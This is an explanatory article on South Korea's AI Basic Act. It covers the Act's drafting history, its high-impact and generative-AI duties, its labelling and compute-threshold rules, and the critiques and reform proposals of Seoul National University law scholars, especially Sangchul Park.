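# Seoul National University scholars and Korea's AI Basic Act

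## The Act and the Seoul National University scholars involved in it

South Korea's AI Basic Act promotes the artificial intelligence industry and places duties on companies that supply AI. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. English-language writers often shorten its official title, which refers to developing AI and laying a foundation for trust, to the AI Framework Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT (hereafter the science ministry), which also regulates telecommunications, led the drafting and now enforces the Act.

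Legal scholars at Seoul National University (SNU) took part in the debate from early on. Sangchul Park, the law professor who has been most active on the Act itself, reports that in 2021 he advised the ministry against its chosen model. He later criticised the finished Act in several articles and joined the presidential council that asked the ministry to amend it. He also wrote a detailed history of the Act, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), in the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review.

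"Brussels" in that title refers to the European Union, whose 2024 AI Act was the model for Korea's. Both laws are horizontal, meaning they apply one set of AI rules to every sector. Under the alternative, context-specific regulation, the authorities for medicine, transport or finance each adapt their existing law to AI. The EU passed its law first but is phasing it in, so Park can call Korea's the first horizontal AI law in full operation.

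### What the Act requires

Much of the Act concerns promoting AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's bilingual contents list (2026) shows a whole chapter on support for training data, start-ups, data centres, skilled staff and overseas sales. Articles added to that chapter help with the cost of using AI products and provide for new research institutes. The main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36 of a separate chapter. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, describes the combination of strategy, promotion and regulation as a powerful instrument but calls the regulatory mandates blunt.

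The Act places duties on "AI business operators", which are either development operators or use operators. Development operators develop and provide AI, while use operators provide products or services using AI that a development operator has supplied. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The Act exempts AI that serves only defence or national security.

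Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or other output by imitating the data it has taken in. Operators must also indicate when generative AI produced an output, and clearly mark artificial sound, images or video that people could hardly tell from the real thing.

Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, which is AI used in a listed area, such as energy, health care or hiring, and likely to affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights significantly. An operator has to check beforehand whether its product belongs in this class and may ask the ministry to confirm. For products that do, Article 34 demands:

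- a risk management plan;
- a plan for explaining the system's results and main criteria, as far as is technically feasible, with an overview of the training data;
- a user protection plan;
- human oversight;
- documents that prove the operator has taken these steps.

Article 35 also requires an operator only to "endeavour" to assess the product's effect on fundamental rights. Operators have a commercial incentive to do so, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

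The safety duty in Article 32 applies to systems with very high training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

Article 36 requires larger foreign operators to appoint a representative in Korea. According to Park, the requirement applies if an operator meets any one of four conditions: annual turnover of 1 trillion won, AI-related turnover of 10 billion won, an average of one million Korean users in the last quarter of the previous year, or an earlier fine under the Act.

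The penalties are small. Ministry officials may investigate a company, inspect its premises and order it to correct or stop a practice, but the highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine: disobeying an order, failing to notify people about high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a local representative. Under those grounds, a company that neglected its risk management plan would be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the problem. The ministry has announced a one-year grace period for fines and investigations, with exceptions for serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses.

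The Act also does not ban any use of AI outright. The EU bans practices such as social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Korean civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, pressed for similar bans but did not get them.

### Statute, Enforcement Decree and guidelines

A company cannot learn its duties from the Act alone. Only the Assembly can change the Act, which repeatedly leaves details to "Presidential Decree". The government sets those details in the Enforcement Decree, a binding regulation it can issue and revise without an Assembly vote. Ministerial notices rank below the Decree, followed by guidelines, in which the science ministry explains how it interprets the rules and what it expects companies to do.

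Every level of the rules contains part of the safety duty. Article 32 of the Act requires risk management for systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but doesn't give the figure. The Decree gives the figure and adds two conditions, and the ministry explains how to comply in a notice and a guideline. The Act also leaves the list of high-impact areas open. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists ten areas and an eleventh category that the government may fill by decree.

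Guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could read the statute differently even if a company has followed them. This risk is practical in Korea because, according to Park, the ministry used the Decree and guidelines to change how the Act works instead of asking the Assembly to amend it. Companies also had little time to study the final versions. The ministry published drafts on 17 September 2025, issued the final Decree on 21 January 2026 and released the guidelines the next day, when the Act took effect.

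### From the 2019 strategy to the vote

The government made an AI law part of official policy in its National AI Strategy of December 2019. It planned a basic legal framework for AI and a regulatory roadmap based on the principle of allowing new technology first and regulating it later. These two aims remained in tension for years. Do Hyun Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, find the same preference for allowing technology first in the national ethical standards of 2020, in which the government endorsed self-regulation and named industry growth as a primary goal.

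The science ministry assigned the drafting to the National Information Society Agency, one of its subordinate bodies, and convened four task forces to support the work, in April 2020, March 2021, June 2022 and August 2023. Their members were mainly practising lawyers, scholars and other specialists. Meanwhile, lawmakers introduced eleven bills of their own, and in February 2023 an Assembly subcommittee approved a merged version.

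That bill contained a clause declaring the allow-first, regulate-later principle. Civic groups attacked the clause, and the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended deleting it in August 2023. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

The next Assembly started over, and on 26 November 2024 its science and communications committee merged 19 bills into one. A note by the law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), names the sponsors of all 19: five bills from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two joint ones. Choi also counts 19 in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, while the Future of Privacy Forum counts 20. During the review, lawmakers dropped the contested clause and replaced "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI", a term Park traces to a Canadian bill that never became law.

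On 17 December the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee admitted that parts of the bill might be incomplete. The chair still wanted it passed and fixed later by amendment, as a law "taken forward with the passenger doors open". Nine days later, 264 of the Assembly's 300 members were present for the full vote; 260 voted in favour, one voted against and three abstained. These figures come from a photo caption in 이 (2026), *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, a ZDNet Korea news report on the Act's revision. Choi notes that both main parties backed the law during a political crisis, after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and the Assembly had impeached him. Given the chair's remark, the margin is better evidence that members agreed on having an AI law than that they were satisfied with this one.

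### The scholars

Sangchul Park is an associate professor at the SNU School of Law, with joint appointments in the university's interdisciplinary programmes for AI and for information security and privacy. By his own account, the ministry's leadership asked experts for their views immediately after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and he advised against copying it because he considered it precautionary rather than risk-based. He also thought that a single package of rules would put the wrong duties on many systems, imposing fairness standards where the danger is physical and safety requirements where the danger is to people's rights. A water plant's control system, for instance, might have to meet rules that make sense only for hiring software.

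He took the argument to the public on 13 December 2023, while the first merged bill was stalled, in an op-ed for the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo with the title "AI Regulation: The EU Model Is Not the Right Answer". The scholarly version is Park (2023), *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, which the Washington International Law Journal published in 2024. It contains a positive proposal as well. Park would sort AI by the task it performs and give each class its own regulatory aims:

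| Type of AI | Regulatory aims in Park's proposal |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Safety |
| Allocative | Fairness and explainability |
| Punitive | Accuracy and explainability |
| Cognitive | Accuracy, robustness and privacy |
| Generative | Limiting infringement and misuse |

International technical standards would then provide the measurements. The scheme addresses the objection he raised in 2021, because no class of system would be subject to duties designed for another.

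Two articles in Korean deal with the Act directly. In the first, from 2024, Park argued that the Assembly should amend the Act before it took effect. "Who Protects Whom and Why It Matters", from 2025, analyses the ministry's draft rules. The 2026 Columbia article brings these criticisms together for foreign readers.

Park has also worked on the revision from inside government. He belongs to the Global Cooperation subcommittee of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy (the AI strategy council), which sets national AI policy. According to Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a September 2025 presidential decree created the council from an earlier committee, enlarged it from 45 to 50 members and also tasked it with coordinating ministries. Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Kim Yun-young Appointed to National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberative Body* (2025) lists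 the country's president as the council's chair and Global Cooperation as one of its eight original subcommittees.

His other route was the Korean Association for AI and Law, where he chaired one of the subcommittees that drafted amendments to the Act. Park states that this draft became the prototype for the council's request to the ministry, although the association's members struggled to reach a consensus. Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* (March 2025) confirms that 65 experts had joined to propose amendments, with the association's president, Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University, in a leading role. The article appeared months before the council existed, so it cannot confirm what the council later took from Park's draft.

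Haksoo Ko, a colleague at the law school, has held more senior public office. *Haksoo Ko*, an undated profile on the OECD's AI policy site, describes him as a professor of data privacy and AI law, co-director of the SNU AI Policy Initiative, associate director of the SNU AI Institute and president of the Korean Association for AI and Law. He went on to chair the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, and held that post in October 2023 when the United Nations chose him for its new advisory body on AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN Appoints Go Hak-su, Chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission* (the headline spells his name differently). The Future of Privacy Forum still names him as chair in 2025, when he discussed changes to data protection law that would make AI development easier. Those changes concern a different statute and don't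 show where he stands on the AI Basic Act.

Yong Lim, also of the law school, wrote *A Tough Balancing Act* with colleagues Do Hyun Park and Eunjung Cho. The paper argues that Korea's attempt to promote AI and keep it safe at the same time led to confusion and some inconsistency in its rules. The journal accepted it in April 2024, eight months before the vote, so it addresses the policy that led to the Act, not the final text. The acknowledgements thank Sangchul Park and Haksoo Ko for comments. Because these scholars read one another's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among scholars with no such ties.

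Engineers and data scientists are harder to find in this debate. In AIIS's *X+AI*, the SNU AI Institute presents itself as a research hub for the whole university and includes AI law and ethics among its subjects, but studying these subjects does not amount to taking a position on the Act. Park writes that computer scientists generally engaged little with the burdens the Act might impose. He names one exception, Alice Oh, a prominent computer scientist from outside SNU. She chaired the council's Global Cooperation division and, he writes, did much to shape its request for amendment.

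### Park's account as evidence

Park describes his method as partly autoethnography, research in which an author uses personal experience to study a wider subject. He says he relies on public information and speaks for himself, not for the council. Other sources confirm his account of the main duties, the size of the fines and the merger of the bills. The evidence for his 2021 advice is a footnote in which he recalls it. He also relays what ministry officials implied informally about why the Act contains regulation at all, which readers cannot check. He cites his own 2025 article for his statement that the statute's defects surfaced "within legal scholarship".

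The science ministry, Park's main target, funded the study through government research grants, which he discloses and calls a sign of Korea's commitment to free speech. Ministry funding is more likely to soften criticism than sharpen it, so it is a poor reason to doubt his harsh verdict. A better reason is that he had opposed the EU model since 2021, by his own account, and was helping to shape the plan to change the Act while he was judging it.

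## Which systems count as high-impact and who must protect whom

The broadest set of duties in the Act applies only to high-impact AI. Article 2 sets two conditions for belonging to this class. The system must be likely to affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights significantly, or to endanger them, and it must operate in a listed area. The ten areas in CSET's translation are:

- energy supply;
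- the production of drinking water;
- systems for providing health care;
- medical devices, including digital ones;
- the safe running of nuclear facilities and handling of nuclear materials;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests;
- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending;
- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
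- public bodies' decisions that affect citizens, such as who qualifies for a service;
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

Software that orders a hospital's stationery would fail the test, because no patient's safety or rights depend on it. Four civic groups, including Minbyun and the digital rights group Jinbonet, had asked for this kind of distinction in their joint opinion on eleven of the bills, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). Nine of those bills regulated "high-risk area AI", and the groups objected that not every system in a risky area is itself risky.

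Park sorts the areas by the kind of harm they involve. AI threatens people's rights in hiring, lending, public services, education, criminal justice and the allocation of health care, and it threatens their safety in energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport.

Articles 33 to 35 impose the same planning, oversight and record-keeping duties in both cases. The Enforcement Decree adds details, which the science ministry's January 2026 guideline on operator duties (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*) reproduces. Operators must publish the main points of their plans and the name and contact details of whoever oversees the system, but may withhold trade secrets. They must keep their records for five years.

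Park argues that explanation and oversight should mean different things for the two kinds of harm. A rejected job applicant needs to know the criteria behind the decision, while for a nuclear plant the useful information is safety standards, test protocols and incident logs. For decisions about rights, he wants a "human in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and would assign this task to the organisation that makes the final decision. For safety, he prefers a "human on the loop", who supervises a system that acts by itself and steps in when something goes wrong, and he would assign this task to developers.

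The duty guideline lets operators vary the amount of oversight and explanation. They may choose constant or occasional human intervention according to the risk, and may explain serious results in detail and minor ones only in general terms. But Park's point is about the kind of oversight and explanation required. His choice of developers for emergency oversight is harder to accept, since a railway company can usually reach its own trains faster than a software supplier can. It also conflicts with his argument later in the same article that developers have no practical way to intervene once a customer is running their system. His proposed amendments avoid this conflict by requiring developers of safety-critical systems to build in the functions that make oversight possible, but not to do the overseeing themselves.

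### How many systems qualify

Article 2 defines generative AI separately from high-impact AI, and none of the ten high-impact areas covers generative AI as such. The statute therefore does not support Park's statement to the news outlet ChosunBiz, quoted by Hornyak (2025) in *Skepticism as South Korea Tackles AI Regulation*, that the bill "mostly classifies most generative AI as high-impact AI". The supplier of a general chatbot has to notify users and label outputs, while a supplier that turns the same model into a tool for rejecting loan applications may also have to meet the high-impact duties.

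The word "bill" suggests Park was speaking about a draft, but the drafts give his remark little support either. None of the eleven bills the civic groups compared named generative AI as a high-risk area, though one left the whole list of high-risk areas to be set by decree.

Park makes a narrower, better-founded complaint in his 2026 article that the ministry has not clarified whether the high-impact rules exclude general-purpose models. Customers can adapt these models to many tasks, so their developers cannot foresee every use. The duty guideline contains a partial answer. An operator that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system and supplies that system becomes its development operator. This rule identifies who is responsible for the new system, but it does not expressly release the original developer.

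The ministry narrowed the class in a separate guideline on which systems qualify. It revised this guideline a week after the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). According to Park's summary of the first version, AI used in hiring or in electricity and water supply qualifies only when the process is fully automated. Health services qualify when medical staff cannot actively intervene. Cars qualify from Level 4, at which a car can drive itself under set conditions without a person ready to take over. The guideline also covers some uses without requiring full automation, such as some loan reviews that AI significantly influences, some police uses of biometric data, trains, and school exams and records.

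Ministry officials responded to criticism of overregulation by saying that few current uses apart from Level 4 cars count as high-impact, and that the rules are meant for future risks. But the Decree exempts self-driving cars, digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships from some or all of the operator duties if their suppliers comply with the law of their own sector. Few of the high-impact duties may therefore apply to Level 4 cars, the ministry's main example of a high-impact system in use today.

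This reply weakens the claim that the high-impact rules currently place a heavy burden on industry, and it strengthens the opposite complaint that the Act is too weak. Heejin Kim, a visiting assistant professor who co-leads the Trustworthy AI Lab at SNU's Graduate School of Data Science, told Hornyak that the Act is narrower in scope than the EU's and has very limited enforcement. Kim said that without concrete means of carrying it out, such a law is "just an empty promise" to people who want the government to reduce AI's risks. Kim said this before the ministry published its final guidelines.

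### The hiring example

Park uses a short supply chain to show how the Act distributes duties. Developer A makes an AI tool for screening job applicants. Reseller B licenses it, unmodified, to company C, which uses it to judge applicant D.

| Party | EU AI Act | Korean Act, as the ministry interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Provider, with high-risk duties | Development operator and use operator, with high-impact duties |
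| Reseller B | Distributor, with light duties | Use operator, with high-impact duties |
| Hiring company C | Deployer, with high-risk duties | User, whom A and B must protect |
| Applicant D | Affected person, whom A and C must protect | Affected person, outside the user protection duty |

The two laws differ most over company C, which EU law treats as a source of risk to applicants and the Korean guidelines treat as a customer that needs protection.

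This result follows from how the ministry interprets "use operator". The definition covers those who provide products or services using supplied AI, and the ministry put more weight on "provide" than on "using". Park writes that it did so out of concern about burdening every industry. A company that uses AI only in its own work is therefore a user, although many had assumed that "use operator" meant a deployer, such as C. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm note, gives examples from the content industry. OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver are development operators, and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models, may be a use operator. A company that makes its own videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user.

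The Act defines an affected person as someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects. But Park finds that only the impact assessment in Article 35 protects affected persons, and operators need only try to carry one out.

In October 2024, two months before the vote, the civic groups warned lawmakers that it was unclear whether a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI would be an operator or a user. They also asked whether a person counts as a user when a public body uses AI to decide their welfare claim. They supported the definitions in Kim Woo-young's bill, which distinguished those who develop and supply AI from those who run it in their own work, but thought its definition of "user" still needed revision. The technology industry association CCIA (2025) also asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from deployers' and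 to limit "user" to the person who finally receives the product or service.

The hiring example covers fewer cases than it seems to. If a recruiter at C makes the final choice, the tool probably isn't high-impact. If nobody does, D can use another statute. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations, or demand an explanation of it (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*). An applicant may have less protection when a recruiter rejects them after relying heavily on an AI score, since neither rule clearly applies.

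### Park's objections

Park mainly objects that the Act protects the wrong party. "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect," he writes. Environmental law protects everyone a hazardous product may harm, including people who never bought it, and he thinks AI law should do the same. He suspects that the ministry's background in telecommunications made the confusion worse. Telecoms law has reason to protect business customers, because they depend on networks that carriers control. AI suppliers generally have no such power over a hospital or a railway, which can protect itself through its contract with the supplier.

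The premise about bargaining power is doubtful in some cases. A start-up has little leverage over a railway company, but a small employer may have just as little over a global AI supplier, and Park cites no evidence on how such contracts divide losses. His argument about D does not depend on that premise. Even if C needs protection, protecting C helps D only when C has to act on what it learns from its supplier. EU law also requires suppliers to inform deployers, but it gives deployers their own duties towards affected people.

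The ministry has tried to close the gap with a guideline. Under it, if a product's users are not the people it directly affects, operators should consider the people affected when they design their user protection plan. Park argues that the Act provides no basis for this. A court would have to choose between the Act's wording, which favours C, and its purpose, which favours D.

Park gives compensation as an example of excessive protection. Item 3-2-3 of the ministry's checklist, on users' rights, calls for efforts to compensate users after an incident, and he thinks ordinary contractual liability is enough for a company like C. The text of his article assigns this duty to use operators, but the table lists only development operators. Under the duty guideline's question-and-answer pages, use operators are to set up a procedure through which users can object to a result or ask for an explanation.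 This fits his text better than his table, but it concerns objections and does not settle who must compensate. The discrepancy does not affect developer A, which is both kinds of operator, but the item would not apply to reseller B if the table is right.

A separate objection is that developers may not control their systems once they are in use. In its checklist, the ministry asks developers to monitor a system in operation, collect feedback, inspect it regularly and provide training. It also recommends that they gather the views of affected people every three or six months. Park replies that a developer who doesn't run the system has no direct contact with those people and no practical way to intervene. The EU makes deployers responsible for monitoring and human oversight during use, and requires providers to design systems that make such oversight possible. The difficulty is greatest with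 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer may not know which operators it is supposed to inform and train.

This objection is strong when A has sold a product that C runs on its own premises. It is weaker when A runs the tool online for C and can see errors as they occur, so a fair rule would have to depend on who has access to the running system.

The duty guideline partly explains how responsibility moves when someone changes a system, so Park goes too far when he writes that neither the statute nor the guidelines do. It lists factors for deciding whether a change is major, including performance, safety, purpose and context of use. It also treats anyone who turns a general-purpose model into a high-impact system, and supplies it, as the development operator. But a gap remains for an employer that alters a purchased tool for its own hiring.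 The employer supplies the tool to no one, so under the ministry's interpretation it seems to remain a user.

Park's last objection is that resellers are often start-ups, so the guidelines may burden a small company for the benefit of a larger customer. In Korea, a reseller shares in monitoring, feedback and human oversight. In the EU, a distributor mainly has to check that a product carries the required conformity mark, withhold products that break the rules and cooperate with the authorities.

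Article 27 of the Decree removes much of this burden. If A has carried out the measures on risk management, explanation and user protection, and B makes no major change to the system, the law treats B as having carried them out too. B resells the tool unmodified, so it would qualify, provided A has carried out those measures. B would still have to arrange human oversight and keep documents.

The guideline's answers also create a new uncertainty. Under one of them, a business that buys a system and "simply operates" it is a use operator and needs a risk management plan. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's view that deployers are users, unless "operates" means running the system as a service for others.

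The mismatch is clearest with impact assessments. Under the ministry's guideline, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), an assessment evaluates how a high-impact product or service will affect people's fundamental rights before an operator provides it. Article 35, in Park's translation, also requires considering groups who are especially vulnerable to AI. Unlike the hiring company, A and B do not know which jobs are being filled or who applies, so in Park's words they "must imagine potential use cases and conduct imaginary assessments". The EU gives the task to deployers, and US government policy gives it to the federal agencies that use AI.

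### Park's remedies

Park believes that courts could reject the ministry's interpretation and read "use operator" to mean a deployer. He relies on the phrase "by use of" in the definition and on the Act's origins in the EU law. The text supports him less than he suggests, because a use operator must also provide an AI product or service, and a company that screens applicants doesn't obviously provide one. Even if he is right, D would gain little, because Article 34 would still require C, as an operator, to protect users, and D is not a user.

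Only an amendment can fix this, and the AI strategy council has asked for one that replaces "user" with "affected person". For the rest, Park proposes to:

- base developers' duties on the purpose for which they intend a system, and exclude developers and distributors of general-purpose models;
- remove duties that belong to the period of use, such as real-time human oversight, except for the duty to build oversight functions into safety-critical systems;
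- move impact assessments to deployers, starting with public bodies, which another statute will require to assess their AI from 28 February 2027.

The second proposal would reduce the burden on A and B without shifting it to C. Park expects sector-specific laws to protect citizens instead. In the hiring example, whether D has enough protection would then depend entirely on employment and data protection law, and a private employer would not at first have to assess how its tool affects applicants.

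### What civil society groups want

The civic groups agree with much of Park's diagnosis. In their 2024 opinion, they also ask for protection of affected people and for separate duties for those who develop AI and those who use it (deployers), divided in a similar way to Park's. Developers would keep technical records, check training data, secure their systems and inform deployers. Deployers would follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, report accidents and explain decisions to the people concerned.

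The groups disagree with Park about how much the Act itself should require. He would leave most duties during use to other laws, while they want those duties in the Act, with penalties for violations. Following a recommendation of the National Human Rights Commission, they want impact assessments to be mandatory, at least for businesses that use high-risk AI. They also object to the words "technically feasible" in the duty to explain, and ask who would be responsible for an important decision made with AI that nobody can explain.

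The groups would also regulate more systems. Their opinion names emotion recognition, immigration control, court decisions and elections among the areas missing from the high-risk list. They want bans too, and cite the EU's prohibition on building face databases from images collected online. In their view, an independent body should enforce the law because the science ministry is too concerned with promoting industry. Park also opposes the ministry's role, but because he would rather have each sector's regulator adapt its own law.

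They also ask for rights that people could use directly, including the rights to get an explanation, to object and to complain to the authorities. The Commission has also called for the law to set out people's rights and a procedure for redress, and Park describes its positions as largely the same as the groups'. Park proposes no comparable set of rights for the Act. After the vote, Chang and colleagues, writing for two of the four groups, still counted weak rights and remedies among the Act's main faults, along with the lack of bans, the narrow high-impact class, the small penalties and the exemption for defence and national security.

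Some lawmakers have since taken up the demand for rights. Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues introduced a separate bill that would give everyone the right to an explanation of an AI decision, a review of it and help with redress, ZDNet Korea reported in September 2026. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections. If the Assembly passes the bill, applicant D may gain these rights whether or not D counts as a "user".

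## Labels on AI output and the safety duty for high-compute systems

Article 31 of the Act affects many more companies than the high-impact rules do, because it applies to any operator whose product or service runs on generative AI. Its three paragraphs respectively require operators to give advance notice about the service as a whole, mark generated output, and clearly disclose realistic synthetic media.

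By late September 2026, the science ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the Act, including 212 about transparency and 117 about the high-impact test, according to the newspaper report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). More companies have to comply with Article 31, the transparency provision, so the count doesn't prove that it is the worst-drafted part of the Act.

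### One image under the marking rules

The operator of an AI image service must give users advance notice, which it can do in the terms of use, on the packaging or on the screen. According to a February 2026 note on the Act by Shin & Kim, the Enforcement Decree waives all or part of the notice and marking duties when the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name, or when an operator uses the AI only in its own internal work.

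While the picture stays inside the service, the operator may put the label on the picture or in the interface around it. Park's example is the Gemini logo in the interface of Google's AI assistant. The image file itself needs no visible or hidden mark.

Once the user downloads or shares the picture, the operator must mark the image itself, not just label it in the interface. The operator can choose a visible mark, such as a logo in the corner, or a machine-readable one, such as metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) or a digital watermark (a hidden pattern that software can detect). An operator that relies on a machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the image.

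The ministry's transparency guideline treats an AI-generated picture that could pass for a news photograph as a deepfake, even if it shows no real person. An on-screen label can be enough while a deepfake stays inside the service, but an exported deepfake needs a mark that people can perceive, not a hidden one. The operator should also consider its main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances.

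| Where the image is | Ordinary generated image | Image that could pass for real |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the service | Label in the interface or on the image | The same, and clearly recognisable |
| Downloaded or shared | Visible mark, or machine-readable mark plus one notice | Visible mark on the image |

An ordinary AI-generated video needs only a notice at the start, while a deepfake video must show its label throughout, for example as a logo. Shin & Kim explain in their note on the content industry that makers of artistic and creative works may instead show the notice separately from the main content, or convey it by non-visible means, so that it doesn't spoil the viewing.

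### Park's objections

Park attributes the overlap between the second and third paragraphs of Article 31 to a drafting error. A realistic picture from an image generator falls under both. The EU's law has a similar pair of rules but applies them to different parties. The provider adds a machine-readable mark, and the deployer labels the deepfake. In Korea, both duties fall on the operator that supplies the service. The ministry nevertheless treats the third paragraph as the basis for its stricter rule on realistic media.

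Park also objects that the notices go to the wrong people. Anyone who types a request into an image generator knows that AI made the result, while the people it might deceive are usually not "users" under the Act. This is a fair criticism of labels inside the service, although the waiver for obvious uses partly addresses it. It is a weaker criticism of the rules for exported images, which, as he acknowledges, protect third parties in practice.

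The extra notice that accompanies a machine-readable mark is harder to defend. Park reports that the chair of the Assembly's science committee directed the ministry to require it. The notice reaches the person who downloads the file but not someone who later sees the image on social media. 조 relays complaints that the requirement makes invisible marks practically unusable. Those complaints seem exaggerated, since one line of text can satisfy the requirement.

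According to Shin & Kim's February note, an operator that gives no advance notice risks a fine, whereas one that fails to mark its output will first receive an order to correct the fault. Once the ministry ends its suspension of fines, omitting the notice Park considers least useful will therefore bring the more immediate penalty. He also doubts that a line in the terms of use amounts to the "prior notice" the Act requires, so a company could follow the Decree and still lose in court.

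Park's objection about coverage is more serious. The Act places no duties on end users, and he writes that they make most deepfakes, though he cites no figures. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because a service must mark a realistic image before it leaves the service. But a downloaded model run on a home computer may produce an unmarked image, and someone who receives a marked image can remove the mark. Shin & Kim find no basis in the Act for penalising non-operators who remove marks. The news outlet Digital Today describes a legislative proposal that would ban damaging, forging or altering marks and require large platforms to support them, with fines of up to 10 million won.

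The rules don't cover professional users either. Shin & Kim give the example of a film studio that uses AI to make an actor look younger. The company that develops the technology and the company that offers it to studios as a service both have transparency duties. The studio counts as a user, and neither it nor the streaming platform has to tell the audience that AI was used.

Park's last objection is that people can remove a visible mark by cropping an image or trimming a clip. Trimming would not remove a logo that appears throughout a deepfake video, but cropping might. For still images, the strictest rule in Article 31 therefore relies on a mark that almost anyone can remove. An operator could presumably also add a hidden watermark, but the rule doesn't require one.

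### Park's remedy and the case for visible marks

Park would make deployers responsible for disclosing their use of AI to affected persons instead of users. He would also require disclosure for a narrower range of AI, as the EU does. For labels on content, he wants the ministry to set only general principles. Each sector's authorities would adapt these to the most harmful misuses, such as sexually exploitative deepfakes and fakes meant to deceive voters, consumers or investors.

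Park would abolish the requirement for visible watermarks and leave invisible ones to self-regulation, with developers adding them and platforms and telecoms carriers detecting them. He admits that the technology is still maturing and that detection will work only if companies agree on shared technical specifications.

That admission is also the best argument for keeping visible marks for now. Viewers learn nothing from a hidden watermark until a platform detects it and displays a warning, which self-regulation would not require any platform to do. They can see a logo without any software, and it stays on the image unless someone deliberately removes it, so people still see it when others share the image without thinking. Hidden marks can disappear too, since a screenshot normally doesn't keep a file's metadata. In Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*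 (2026), the ministry calls watermarks a "minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes and says that they reflect a global trend.

The law could require both kinds of mark. In July 2026 the opposition lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo introduced a bill that would require development operators to add machine-readable marks and use operators to add visible ones, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bill would meet the objection of a lawyer quoted by 조 that the companies that build the models are the ones technically able to add invisible marks. The film studio would still have no duty. Another July bill, from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party, would exempt simple editing such as colour correction.

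### The compute threshold

Article 32, the safety duty, applies to far fewer companies. It covers the most advanced systems, and Park traces it partly to a California bill, SB 1047, that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Under Article 24 of the Decree, a system must meet three conditions at once:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOPs in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and significant effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

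A huge system that poses no such risk is exempt, and so is a dangerous one whose developer trained it with less compute.

A rule of thumb shows how large 10²⁶ is. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, times the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. For each parameter and token, about two operations go into running the model and four into working out how to adjust it. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would just pass the threshold:

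6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶

If the same model were trained on half as much text, its compute would fall well below the Korean threshold but would still be about five times the EU threshold for general-purpose models, which is 10²⁵.

Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model had reached the threshold. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but warns that such figures are speculative. If the estimates are roughly right, the duty applies to a few American companies, which would submit their safety results through their representatives in Korea.

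*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, presents the high compute threshold as one of several ways the ministry kept the law's reach small. The article gives the threshold in operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but the Decree counts total operations. ITIF instead objects that compute thresholds and labelling rules create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

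### Is training compute still a good measure?

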